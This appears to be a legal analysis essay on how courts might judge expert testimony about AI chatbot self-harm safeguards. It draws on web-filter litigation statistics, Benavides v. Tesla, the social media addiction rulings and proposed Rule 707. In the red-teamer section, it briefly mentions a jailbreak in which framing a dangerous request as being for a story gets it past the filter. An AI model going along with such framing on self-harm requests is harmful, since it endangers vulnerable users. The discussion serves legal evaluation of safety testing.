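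The judges concluded that nobody could build a filter that avoided both kinds of error. Each company had between eight and a few dozen reviewers, while the web grew by about 1.5 million pages a day, so the companies often classified a whole site at once. One filter blocked every page of the news magazine Salon because the magazine ran a regular column about sex. The companies kept their lists secret even from the libraries that bought the filters. One company, N2H2, joined the case only to protect its confidential material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jurisdictional Statement*.

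The panel struck down the law in May 2002, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for four justices that a library may decide what to offer online, just as it decides which books to buy. He thought the ease of having a filter switched off "dispelled" any concern about false alarms. Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer, who supplied the other two votes, also relied on that ease. Kennedy added that if a library could not unblock a site or switch off the filter for an adult, someone could still bring a case about that library. The Los Angeles Times' *Web Porn Filters at Libraries Upheld* said the Court had not looked very deeply into how the law would work in practice.

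The justices who upheld the law did not need to reject the panel's findings about errors, because in their view a false alarm does little harm if the user can easily undo it. By that reasoning, a chatbot does a nurse little harm if it refuses her question but answers once she explains herself, and much more if it suspends her account for a month. Developers cannot rely on this argument for every safeguard, because a self-harm filter that anyone can switch off on request would not protect a suicidal teenager.

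### Stark's study

For the COPA trial, the Justice Department hired Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. He had a low opinion of the studies that the ACLU's expert cited. His course notes, *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, record that the pages in one study came from a Google search for "free adult sex" and that another study used at most 30 pages.

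Stark wanted random samples, and he wanted them from more than one population, because a filter that does well on famous sites may do badly on obscure ones. His slides, Stark (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Internet Content Filters*, describe three kinds of page:

- **Pages that people might find.** He had 50,000 random pages from Google's search index and a million from the index of Microsoft's MSN.
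- **Pages that people do find.** He sampled from about 1.3 billion searches, a week's worth on AOL, MSN and Yahoo, and took the first ten results of each.
- **Pages that people find most often.** He took the first ten results of the 685 most popular searches.

The government had to subpoena the search companies for much of this data. Google refused to comply, and a court made it hand over the 50,000 pages but no searches, as techpartner.news' *Internet is 99 percent porn free* reports.

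A team under Paul Mewett, a consultant who also testified for the government, then sorted the pages by hand. Of the 63,105 pages that worked, 60,833 had no nudity and no reference to sex, and 1,382 were adult entertainment. The other 890 fell in between, such as nudes in art. Mewett's team ran the filters on the adult pages and on random samples of the clean ones, testing 15 combinations of product and setting. Unlike Edelman's list, this design let the team calculate both a miss rate and a false alarm rate, and specify which pages each rate applied to.

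### One filter in several populations

The strictest filter in the study was AOL's, on the setting for "mature teens", although AOL also offered stricter settings for younger children. In the Google sample, 1.1% of pages were adult. The filter missed 8.9% of these and blocked 22.6% of the clean pages. For 100,000 pages from the index, counting every page that isn't adult as clean, the result is:

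| | Adult pages | Clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,100 | 98,900 |
| Blocked | 1,002 | 22,351 |
| Let through | 98 | 76,549 |

The filter correctly classifies 91% of adult pages and 77% of clean ones, but it blocks about 22 clean pages for every adult page it blocks because clean pages are far more common. A self-harm filter on ChatGPT also checks far more harmless items than harmful ones.

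The example also shows why the 2002 figures should not be compared with these. Finnell's percentages were the share of blocked sites that were harmless, while Stark's are the share of harmless pages that a filter blocked. AOL's filter has an overblocking rate of 22.6% by Stark's measure and 96% (22,351 out of 23,353) by Finnell's. An expert who gives a court an "overblocking rate" should first have to say what it is a share of.

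The results also changed with the population, although the filter and the setting stayed the same:

| Where the pages came from | Share that were adult | Adult pages missed | Clean pages blocked | Clean pages blocked per adult page blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's index | 1.1% | 8.9% | 22.6% | About 22 |
| Sampled searches | 1.7% | 6.2% | 12.5% | 7.6 |
| Most popular searches | 14.1% | 1.3% | 19.6% | About 1.1 |

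A company could truthfully advertise that this filter misses about one adult page in 77, while a critic could truthfully say that it misses one in 11. The gap probably exists because filter companies checked the most popular sites first, since a child was most likely to reach those. A developer that tunes its safeguards on the most common kinds of dangerous request may similarly get excellent results on those and much worse ones on unusual requests.

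The measured error rate also depends on the unit counted. In the sampled searches, the filter missed 6.2% of adult pages, but the figure rose to 15.6% when Stark counted by search instead of by page. A search can return several adult pages, and presumably it counted as a failure if the filter missed even one.

Lowell Reed, the judge in the COPA case, distrusted the false alarm rates because Mewett could not always limit a filter to sexual material (Reed 2007, *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales*). AOL's teen setting also blocked violent pages, so some of the 22,351 "clean" pages in the example may be pages the filter was meant to block. This serious flaw means the 22 to 1 ratio is probably too high. But the imbalance remains with another filter, ContentProtect. On a customised setting, it blocked only 1.4% of clean pages in the Google sample and missed 28.3% of adult ones. In 100,000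 pages, it would still block about 1,385 clean pages and only 789 adult ones.

Stark's figures also qualify the library panel's view that a more effective filter must block more harmless pages. That is usually true when a company makes a single filter stricter, but not when one product is better than another. In the Google sample, MSN's pornography setting missed 16.8% of adult pages and blocked 19.6% of clean ones, while a rival called SafeEyes missed 16.2% and blocked 3.3%. MSN's setting may have blocked other kinds of material on purpose, so the real gap could be smaller. A plaintiff who says that a chatbot's safeguards were badly designed would benefit from finding a comparison like this to rebut the defence that catching more dangerous conversations would have meant interrupting more harmless ones.

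### How the government's study helped its opponents

The Justice Department had paid for evidence that filters fail, and Stark found that the weakest ones let through about 60% of the adult pages in Google's index. But during the trial Hansen told reporters that "filters are more than 90 percent effective, according to Stark", as the Sun Journal reported. Hansen's statement was true of AOL's filter, but it omitted the weaker filters and the clean pages that AOL's filter blocked.

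Reed ruled for the ACLU in March 2007. He found that filters generally block about 95% of sexually explicit material. He took that figure from the ACLU's expert, and Reed noted that much of the government's study agreed with it. For the most popular searches, all but two filters blocked at least 90% of adult pages. He considered misses more important than false alarms here, because the aim was to protect children and a parent could unblock a page.

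The government's biggest problem was that it had measured how well filters worked but not how well COPA would. It had to show that COPA would work better than filters, but it offered no estimate of how much COPA would block. Reed decided that the law did not apply to foreign websites, and Stark's data showed that 56% of the adult pages in Google's index were foreign. Even if every American site had obeyed, the law could have reached only 44% of the adult pages in the index. A filter that missed 9%, or even 50%, of adult pages would still have blocked a larger share.

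Reed's choice of population exaggerated the advantage of filters over COPA. Only about 12% of the adult pages in the sampled searches were foreign, so COPA could have reached up to 88% of the adult pages that people came across. That is a larger share than 11 of the 15 filter settings blocked. Reed set these figures aside because he thought the indexes were a more accurate measure of how many explicit sites were foreign. He may have been right, but children find pages through search engines rather than by drawing them at random from an index, and Reed cited the popular searches when they favoured filters.

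Reed was probably still right about the outcome. The 88% figure holds only if every American site obeys and every age check works. The government had brought fewer than 20 prosecutions for obscenity alone between 2000 and 2005, and its own expert conceded that payment cards do not prove age, because minors have them too. An appeals court upheld Reed's ruling in 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year.

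The same gap could appear in a case about a chatbot. Suppose the expert for an injured teenager's parents proves that the developer's filter missed 9% of dangerous conversations. If the legal question is whether a different design would have been safer, she still has to test that design on the same conversations.

### Web pages and conversations

Stark's method would suit a developer's logs fairly well. An expert could use it to report both kinds of error for each relevant population, such as all users, teenagers, and users who mention suicide. Stark reported lower confidence limits, which suited a client who wanted to prove that filters fail at least a certain percentage of the time. To support a developer's claim that its safeguard works, the expert would need to report upper limits instead.

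Other parts of the method carry over less well to chatbots. Blocking a web page does not change its wording, so Stark could take his samples from Google's index once and run every filter on them, but a chatbot's user can rephrase a refused request within seconds. Reed found that it was difficult for children to get round filters, but he relied on testimony about passwords and proxy sites, and nobody had tested this by asking a group of teenagers to try. Stark's miss rates therefore have the same limits as results from a fixed list of prompts.

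People's behaviour can also distort the logs. The judges in the library case suspected that readers who knew about the filter had stopped requesting certain sites. Users who expect a chatbot to refuse may also stop asking, or may disguise their requests so that reviewers don't recognise them.

Labelling was easier for web pages too, though by less than it first appears. Of the 2,272 pages that Mewett's team placed outside the clean category, 890, or 39%, were not adult entertainment either. Those 890 were only 1.4% of the 63,105 working pages because most of the web has nothing to do with sex. Stark's published error rates cover only the adult and clean pages, so they leave out the art, education and similar pages that people were most likely to disagree about. Leaving them out can make a filter look more accurate than it is, just as leaving out inconclusive answers can for a firearms examiner.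 With conversations about suicide, the uncertain cases may well be the ones that matter most.

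## Ruling on whether the expert may testify

As of early December 2026, no known American ruling had decided whether an expert on a chatbot's safeguards may testify. Few of the suits have reached that stage. In September, OpenAI was still asking a federal court to dismiss the case over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360. The first judge to rule on such an expert will have to reason from rulings about other products, and the most useful of these concerns a car.

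### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

Autopilot had safeguards against inattentive drivers. The car sensed whether the driver was putting pressure on the steering wheel and warned him if he wasn't. After repeated warnings, it locked him out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive. Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon argued that these safeguards were too weak. In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which experts the jury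 could hear.

The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, relied on the car's logs, which showed that McGee had triggered 23 lockouts in three months. On average, he restarted Autopilot two and a half minutes later, because parking the car and setting off again cleared the lockout. In Moore's opinion, a one-week lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla answered that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of all the later ones, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Bloom found this argument persuasive but admitted Moore's opinion, because the law requires expert testimony to be reliable but doesn't require certainty. She also let Moore testify that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, and that the car should have braked or sounded a warning when it detected obstacles.

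Bloom excluded two of Moore's other opinions. He thought that Tesla had trained owners badly, but he didn't explain what they should have learned or how that would have prevented the crash. He also thought it risky to let drivers use "beta" software, and gave no reason except that the opinion "speaks for itself". Bloom admitted a similar opinion about training from Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems, who had cited McGee's testimony, admissions by Tesla's own experts, and a Tesla survey in which nearly 7% of respondents believed that the name Autopilot meant the car could drive itself.

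Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to show that no car of the Tesla's model year would have avoided the crash. He ran some of the tests in daylight, at 25 miles per hour, with the target straight ahead and facing away. Judge Bloom excluded those because they offered no insight into a night-time collision with the side of an SUV. She admitted the tests he had run at night and at about the speed of the crash. Harrington had left the driver-assistance features off in every test, but the parties disputed how much of Autopilot was still working when McGee pressed the accelerator. Bloom left that question to the jury and said she would probably instruct jurors about the difference.

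In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded $200 million in punitive damages on top of its share of the compensation.

One part of the expert ruling looks too generous. To support his opinion about lockouts, Moore cited undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an empirical study. Bloom agreed with Tesla that they hardly amounted to one, but accepted them as part of his experience. She wrote that his method was not "so unreliable" as to justify exclusion, which comes close to making the opponent prove unreliability. Rule 702 puts the burden on the side offering the expert, as she had acknowledged earlier in the order. The logs probably supported the opinion well enough without the conversations.

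### The social media rulings

Families, school districts and states have sued the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over how the platforms' design affects children. Most of the reported rulings on experts have gone against the companies. In the California state cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let ten of the plaintiffs' experts testify, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). The companies had accused the experts of cherry-picking, extrapolating too far from the data, and lumping together sites that differ too much.

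The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused in February 2026 to block six experts from testifying about disruption and costs to schools, according to Law360. In March she excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts. The companies therefore couldn't present expert testimony that social media does not harm children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). In July she admitted a damages expert for 29 states.

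Hollingsworth LLP, a law firm that defends manufacturers, argues that Gonzalez Rogers's rulings were too lax and repeat the mistake that the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to correct. Its lawyers contrast the rulings with recent cases over Sig Sauer pistols and the blood-pressure drug valsartan, in which courts examined the experts' reasoning more closely and excluded them. The firm has an obvious interest in strict rulings, but the companies' complaint that the experts had not reliably connected the alleged harms to particular design features would be a good one in a chatbot case. A psychologist who has read twenty studies of chatbots in general may know very little about how a particular filter setting affected a particular boy.

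A court can also exclude expert evidence because it comes too late. In July 2026 Kuhl barred part of an expert report from Snap because it went beyond newly produced account data and came too late for the plaintiff to answer, though she allowed the new data, according to Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* (2026). An AI developer that reruns its safety tests a month before trial should expect similar treatment.

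### Questioning the test

Suppose the injured teenager's parents are in federal court, and an engineer for the developer wants to testify that its self-harm filter is "99% effective". Before the product's launch, his team ran 2,000 dangerous messages through the filter, which flagged 1,980 of them. The judge holds a hearing without the jury. The developer must show that the opinion more likely than not satisfies Rule 702, and the judge works through the considerations in *Daubert*.

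She first considers whether anyone has tested the claim. "Effective" is too vague to test, but "flags at least 99% of messages in which a user describes a plan" can be tested, and the engineer's team did so. A test is not always legally required, and Bloom noted that courts in her circuit let engineers rely on knowledge and experience alone. A judge should be more reluctant to accept that from a software expert. Moore could not send McGee back to Key Largo with a one-week lockout in force, but an expert with access to the old filter can rerun the boy's messages at a lower threshold in an afternoon. An expert who hasn't done this should have a good reason, such as the developer's refusal to allow it.

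Peer review will seldom help much. A journal may have published the set of test messages, but that doesn't show how this filter performed on them. The judge can ask instead whether anyone outside the company had enough access to find a mistake and was free to publish it. She can also ask why the developer ran the test. When *Daubert* went back to the federal appeals court in San Francisco in 1995, the judges gave more weight to research that experts had done independently of the lawsuit. The engineer's test was independent in that sense because his team ran it before the boy was hurt, but a company about to launch a product has other reasons to want a good score.

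The engineer is measuring the filter's miss rate, but the error rate that matters under *Daubert* is the error in his measurement. That error depends on how many messages he used and how often his graders got the answer wrong. An expert's testimony can be reliable even if it reports that a filter misses 40% of dangerous messages, and a reported miss rate of 1% may be worthless if nobody checked the grader.

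On standards, the industry has no agreed protocol to hold the engineer to. The judge wants to see a written plan that defined a miss before the results came in, a record of the version tested, and an account of any messages the team left out. Terms without a settled meaning can also cause trouble, as "beta" did for Moore, who could not show that carmakers used the word consistently. If the engineer says the filter was "extensively red-teamed", meaning that people deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses, he should have to explain who did it, for how long, and what they found.

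General acceptance should give the engineer no difficulty, because counting how many known examples a filter catches is a standard way to evaluate software.

The judge can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for federal judges, for background. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies published its fourth edition at the end of 2025, adding a chapter on AI. The manual does not bind her, and a general chapter cannot settle whether a particular test of a filter was sound.

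### The engineer's 99%

The hardest question for the engineer comes under Rule 702(d), which requires the opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. The committee that drafted the 2023 amendment reworded this part because jurors often can't tell when an expert claims more than the data support. Chance is not the problem, since with 20 misses in 2,000 the upper confidence bound is only about 1.5%. But to get from his test to the boy, the engineer has to assume that:

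- the test messages resemble what teenagers write;
- a filter that works on single messages also works on a conversation lasting weeks;
- the developer acted on what the filter flagged;
- the boy's account was running the same filter at the same threshold.

He needs evidence for each of these. If he has none, the judge could rule as follows:

> The engineer may testify that the filter flagged 1,980 of 2,000 test messages if he explains who wrote them, in what language, and which version and threshold he tested. He may not call the filter "99% effective" or testify that it would have protected this boy. The developer must give the parents' expert the messages and the result for each one before the engineer testifies.

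A stricter judge might exclude the test altogether, as Bloom excluded the daylight crashes. That decision should depend on the transcript. If the boy wrote openly about a plan, the test's single explicit messages are a fair, if easy, version of what the filter had to catch. If he only hinted at it over several weeks, the test measured something else, and the jury may be better off without it.

The developer might try to avoid the hearing by calling the engineer as an ordinary witness, but Rule 701 bars such witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge, which include opinions about how well a filter works. Federal procedure usually excuses employees from the detailed written report that a hired expert must provide. The judge can order one anyway, and she should do so when the testimony includes a figure as persuasive as 99%.

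### Forty failed conversations

The parents' expert spent a month talking to the preserved chatbot while posing as a depressed 15-year-old boy. She offers 40 transcripts in which it discussed methods of suicide or discouraged the boy from telling his parents, but she did not save the conversations that went well. She concludes that the chatbot's safeguards "routinely fail".

The transcripts are good evidence that the product could fail in these ways, and an expert can explain what the failures have in common. But like Offlimits's video, the transcripts cannot show how often the product fails, and she threw away the records needed to check whether it fails "routinely".

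The judge must also decide whether the 40 conversations are enough like the boy's. Bloom addressed a related question in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), where the plaintiffs wanted to tell jurors about other Tesla crashes, including one in Kanagawa, Japan. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a defence-side account, she excluded a large set of incidents as unfairly prejudicial and allowed only a few that closely resembled McGee's. The expert's conversations are experiments rather than earlier accidents, so they can't show what the developer knew before the boy was hurt. But they carry a similar risk of prejudice, because hearing 40 disturbing transcripts read aloud could easily persuade jurors that the chatbot does this all the time.

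> The expert may present the transcripts that match the boy's conversations in length, subject and openness, and may explain how the safeguard failed in them. She must disclose that she kept only transcripts in which it failed. She may not testify that the safeguards fail "routinely", "usually" or at any particular rate.

The expert could fix most of these problems before trial. She could write 400 conversations in advance, run them all and keep every result. If the safeguard failed in 40 of them, she could testify to a 10% failure rate on her scripts. She would still need logs of real conversations to testify about the failure rate among users.

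She may not have to design a better chatbot. Tesla objected that Cummings couldn't explain how its engineers should have built the warning system, and Bloom replied that under Florida law the only question is whether the car performed as a reasonable consumer would expect. California uses that test too, but its supreme court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test suits only products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. The court also held that experts generally may not testify about what ordinary consumers expect. If the San Francisco judge decides that chatbots are too complicated for the consumer test, the parents will need an expert who can compare the risks and benefits of a stricter filter.

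This expert also may not testify that a working filter would have saved the boy. Bloom let Moore predict that McGee would have driven more carefully to avoid a week without Autopilot, because the logs showed how eager McGee was to get it back. A prediction about a suicidal teenager would have to come from a psychiatrist and would need evidence of how the boy had responded to earlier offers of help.

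### The red-teamer

The parents also call a security specialist who has spent eight years breaking into AI systems. His three opinions are that the filter lets dangerous questions through if the user says they are for a story, that the developer's safeguards were "far below industry standard", and that nine out of ten determined teenagers would get past them.

*Kumho* allows experts to rely on experience, but under the committee note to Rule 702 they must explain how their experience leads to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. Bloom quoted that requirement when she excluded Moore's opinion about beta software. Applying the requirement to the three opinions gives quite different results.

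The point about stories is easy to check, because the specialist can demonstrate it on the preserved version, state how many tries he needed, and give the other side his exact prompts. The demonstration must also fit the case. It is directly relevant if the boy told the chatbot that he was writing a story. If he never tried to disguise anything, it concerns a weakness that did not contribute to his injury.

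To compare the filter with the rest of the industry, the specialist needs to name other products, say when he tested them, and describe how they responded to the same requests. Cummings could make such a comparison because General Motors had openly limited its system to suitable highways. Confidentiality agreements often prevent red-teamers from giving these details, though a judge might let the specialist disclose them under a protective order. If he still can't, neither the other side nor the judge can examine his basis for the comparison.

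Nothing in his experience supports "nine out of ten". He has attacked systems himself, and has not watched a sample of teenagers try.

> The specialist may demonstrate the story technique if the boy's transcript shows that he used something similar. He may compare the filter with products he identifies, as they were at the time of the injury. He may not estimate how many teenagers would get past the filter.

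### The same experts under Frye

In a *Frye* state, the judge asks what the field accepts, so she first has to decide who belongs to the field. Many of the people who know most about AI safeguards work for a few developers, which have a financial interest in what the field accepts. Two state supreme courts have dealt with versions of this problem.

In *People v. Kelly* (1976), the source of California's version of the test, prosecutors relied on a police officer to show that scientists accepted voiceprint identification. The state's supreme court doubted that one witness could speak for a whole field, especially one who had built his career on the technique. New York's highest court went further in *People v. Williams* (2020), a case about the DNA program FST. The medical examiner's office had developed and controlled the program, and the court wrote that support should come from people with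 no professional interest in its acceptance.

Taken strictly, that would exclude almost everyone who has tested a leading chatbot from the inside. A judge could reasonably count developers' employees as members of the field but not treat their agreement as enough. She would also want to hear from university researchers, government testers such as AISI, statisticians, and clinicians who study suicide. She will not need insiders for many questions. For example, any statistician can explain whether a failure rate can be calculated from 40 saved failures.

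The outcome also depends on how broadly the judge describes the method. Red-teaming is a widely accepted way to find weaknesses, and AI companies and governments both use it. But that acceptance does not extend to estimating a rate from the results. Testers choose attacks they expect to work, and they stop or change direction depending on what they find. The standard formulas for estimating a rate assume a random sample, or at least a known sampling method. The specialist's nine out of ten would therefore also fail under *Frye*. If he had followed a fixed plan and reported that 12 of 50 planned attacks on the filter succeeded, the count should pass, as long as he did not present it as the rate among users.

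How the judge describes the expert's method matters most in Illinois, where judges ask only whether the field accepts the method, not the conclusion. If an Illinois judge describes the method only as "red-teaming", the court could admit almost any conclusion the expert draws from it. California avoids some of this danger because *Kelly* also requires proof that the expert followed correct procedures in the particular case. But California courts apply *Kelly* only to new scientific techniques, so opinions that rest openly on personal experience may have to satisfy only *Sargon*.

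### Later fixes

Developers frequently change their safeguards, often after a death has made the news. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the use of a later fix to prove negligence, a defect, or the need for a warning. The usual explanation is that companies might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. If the developer lowered its threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 a month after the boy was hurt, the parents could not use that change to argue that 0.9 was too high.

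The parents could use the change for other purposes, such as showing that a threshold of 0.8 was feasible if the developer disputes it. If the engineer testifies that 0.9 was the safest workable setting, the parents' lawyer can probably ask him why the company abandoned it. The rule covers only changes made after the injury, so a fix that the company released while the boy was still chatting, but never applied to his account, can be admitted.

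California's rule is narrower because it does not apply to strict product liability, as the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). Jurors in Proceeding No. 5431 may therefore hear about OpenAI's parental controls and later model updates as evidence that the earlier ChatGPT was defective, but jurors in Judge Seeborg's courtroom may not.

Test results are harder to classify under Rule 407. Many federal courts hold that the rule covers repairs but not investigations of what went wrong. By that reasoning, OpenAI's measurements of how often GPT-4o gave undesired answers could be admissible even though evidence of the model that replaced it is not. But OpenAI published only the 52% improvement in the updated GPT-5, which reveals the fix along with the failure. The parents' lawyers would do better to get the rate for GPT-4o alone.

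A judge deciding whether to admit an expert's testimony can consider a fix that the jury may never hear about, because the only evidence rules that bind her at that stage are those on privilege. Bloom did something like this when Tesla argued that there was no evidence that a one-week lockout would change how people drove. She pointed out that Tesla had since introduced one and could hardly claim to have done so without considering the safety benefit.

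### Custom and published frameworks

The developer may also call an expert to testify that its safeguards matched those of its competitors. Tesla made this argument about Autopilot, noting that no standards body had recommended limiting such systems to particular roads. Bloom answered that compliance with industry standards is merely evidence that a product is not defective. A federal appeals court applied this principle in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), holding tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tugs carried them. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), California's supreme court allowed evidence of industry practice in design cases, but only if it is relevant to something besides how common the practice is, such as what a safer design would cost.

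Industry custom deserves less weight for chatbots than for cars, because only a handful of companies make them, those companies copy one another, and a practice may be only a few months old. An expert should identify which companies did what when the injury occurred. Evidence that one competitor already ended conversations that the defendant's chatbot allowed to continue would help the parents a good deal, as General Motors' restrictions helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*.

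A published safety framework is a company's own account of how it will manage certain risks, so following it proves mainly that the company kept its word. That can be important in a deception case, but in an injury case its importance depends on what the framework says. The frameworks that California requires under SB 53 concern catastrophic risks, and a company could comply fully with its own without having tested how its chatbot treats a suicidal teenager. Compliance would be more persuasive if the framework covered the harm in question, set a measurable limit in advance, and let an outside auditor check the result. A company that breaks its own framework is not automatically negligent, because such a rule would encourage companies to promise as little as possible.

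### Proposed Rule 707

A proposed federal rule on AI evidence would not settle these questions, although some lawyers expect it to. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 for a different situation, in which a party offers "machine-generated" evidence without an expert. The committee's example is facial recognition, where the witness may have pressed a button without knowing how the system works.

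The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published a new draft of the proposal after the public comments. The draft applies to "a product of artificial intelligence" that would count as expert opinion if a human witness gave it. The party offering this evidence would have to show that it meets Rule 702's requirements for expert opinion. That party would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain how the system produced the result, though a judge could accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". It would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The draft exempts facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof, and it defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

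The original proposal drew more than 70 written comments. Most commenters on the wording thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wanted a rule soon because they saw prosecutors already using AI output without experts. The American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the proposal, according to ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation predicted in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The revised draft partly answers that objection by normally requiring an expert.

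On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the new draft out for comment, and in June it told its parent committee that it wanted to study the matter further with technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any such rule was now more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October. LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants, urged it in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* to discuss how anyone could challenge AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

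The engineer, the parents' expert and the red-teamer would all testify in person, so Rule 702 governs their testimony with or without the new rule. Rule 702 also covers an AI model that one of them used to grade conversations. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin takes the same view of the existing rules in an article that Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises. He sees a gap only where non-experts repeat what an AI system produced.

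That gap could still matter in a safeguard case. Suppose the parents have a records clerk read out that the filter gave one of the boy's messages a score of 0.95 for self-harm. The score's accuracy is irrelevant if they want to prove that the developer had a warning. But if they offer it to prove that the boy was suicidal that night, they are using the score as expert testimony, and someone should have to show that the filter's scores are reliable.

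The draft's explanatory note has no legal force, but it is also useful now. It lists questions for judges that they can already ask the engineer under Rule 702: whether developers validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators had access to it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether the opponent has received enough information to challenge it.

### How strict to be

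Strict gatekeeping can favour the developer, which holds most of the evidence, even when it looks neutral. The 1995 *Daubert* decision favours testimony based on research that predates the lawsuit, and almost nobody outside the company could have done any. Excluding the parents' only expert usually ends the case, whereas if the developer loses its expert, its lawyer can still attack the parents' evidence.

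Admitting weak testimony is just as serious a worry, because cross-examination often failed to expose weak forensic experts. Jurors who hear a confident expert say that a chatbot "routinely" endangers children have no way to know that she discarded the conversations that went well. Lenient rulings do not reliably help injured people either, because a judge who admits the red-teamer's figure of nine out of ten will find it hard to exclude the engineer's figure of 99%.

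Rule 702 sets the same standard for both sides, even when one has less data. Lowering it for that side would be a mistake, because a lack of data does not make a guess more accurate. But the judge can consider who could have produced better evidence. An engineer who could have tested whole conversations but chose to test single messages has no excuse for the gap. If the parents' expert lacks a failure rate because the developer refused to provide a sample of its logs, the judge should settle the dispute over access before she rules on the expert. Federal procedure allows her to postpone deciding whether to end the case while the parents get the facts they need. If the developer still refuses after she orders it to produce the logs, she can bar its engineer from giving the jury any failure rate of his own.

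## Neutral experts and court-supervised tests

Suppose the judge in the injured teenager's case has let both experts testify, within limits. The developer's engineer tested 2,000 single messages, and the parents' expert ran 400 scripted conversations. Neither measured how often the old chatbot failed teenagers who talked to it for weeks. The judge can order a joint test, question the experts together, or appoint someone who works for neither side.

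A joint test is usually the cheapest of these. The judge can press the two experts to agree on a procedure, run it once and share the results. They may still disagree about what the results mean, but they will have the same data. A developer that benefits from delay could quarrel over every prompt, so the judge should set a deadline and settle any remaining disputes.

Australian courts often hear opposing experts side by side, a practice lawyers call concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The judge puts each question to both experts, who can also question each other. This costs little and quickly shows where they really disagree. But it can favour the more confident speaker, and it can't supply data that neither expert collected. In an American case, it works best in a pretrial hearing without a jury.

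### Three kinds of appointment

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint an expert witness of her own choosing if that person consents. The expert must tell both sides the findings, and either side may question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine the expert at trial. Both sides can still call their own experts. In most civil cases, the parties pay the appointed expert in shares that the judge sets. California's Evidence Code gives state judges a similar power, so the judge in Proceeding No. 5431 could also appoint an expert.

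The main risk is that jurors will believe a neutral expert too readily, especially if the judge tells them that the court appointed the expert. The rule's drafters acknowledged the complaint that such experts acquire an "aura of infallibility". An early edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* reported that appointed experts strongly influence case outcomes.

A technical adviser helps the judge understand the evidence, much as a law clerk helps with the law, according to *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court*. Courts appoint advisers under their inherent authority rather than Rule 706. Advisers are quicker and cheaper because they don't testify, but for the same reason the parties have no automatic right to cross-examine them. An adviser's mistake could sway the judge without either side knowing.

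A special master is more like an assistant judge. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a master can hold hearings, compel evidence and recommend findings. Unless the parties consent, the judge can use a master for trial findings only on issues that no jury will decide, and only if there are exceptional conditions or difficult calculations. She can also appoint one for matters before or after trial that no available judge can handle promptly. If a party objects to a master's factual finding, the judge normally has to decide the point afresh, so the parties may pay to argue it twice. She can charge more of the master's fee to the party that made the appointment necessary, which might discourage a developer from obstructing access to its logs.

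All three are uncommon. Joe Cecil studied the subject for the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts. He told CancerNetwork (*Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*) that in 1990 his team found far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than actual appointments. *Federal Circuit Allows But Discourages Court-Appointed Experts* criticises judges for their reluctance to appoint experts and points out that Rule 706 does not limit appointments to rare cases.

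### The breast implant panels

In the 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, blaming them for diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Two federal judges appointed panels of four scientists in 1996. Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001), in *Neutral Science Panels*, compared them:

| | Oregon panel | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Technical advisers to one judge | Rule 706 witnesses for trials across the country |
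| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Time | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | About $2.1 million, more than half of it for the experts' own lawyers |

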